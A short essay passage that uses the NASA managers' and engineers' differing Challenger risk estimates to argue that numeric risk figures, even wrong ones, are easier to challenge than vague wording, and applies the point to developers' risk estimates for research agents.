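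Whether a false number does harm depends on how people use it. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some of its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers' figure was dangerous as a reason to keep flying, but it was easy to challenge because it implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expect to lose only one. If the managers had called the risk "very low", nobody could have shown how far their estimate was from the engineers'. A developer's guess about its research agent would help critics in the same way, as long as no regulator accepted it as proof that the agent met a target.
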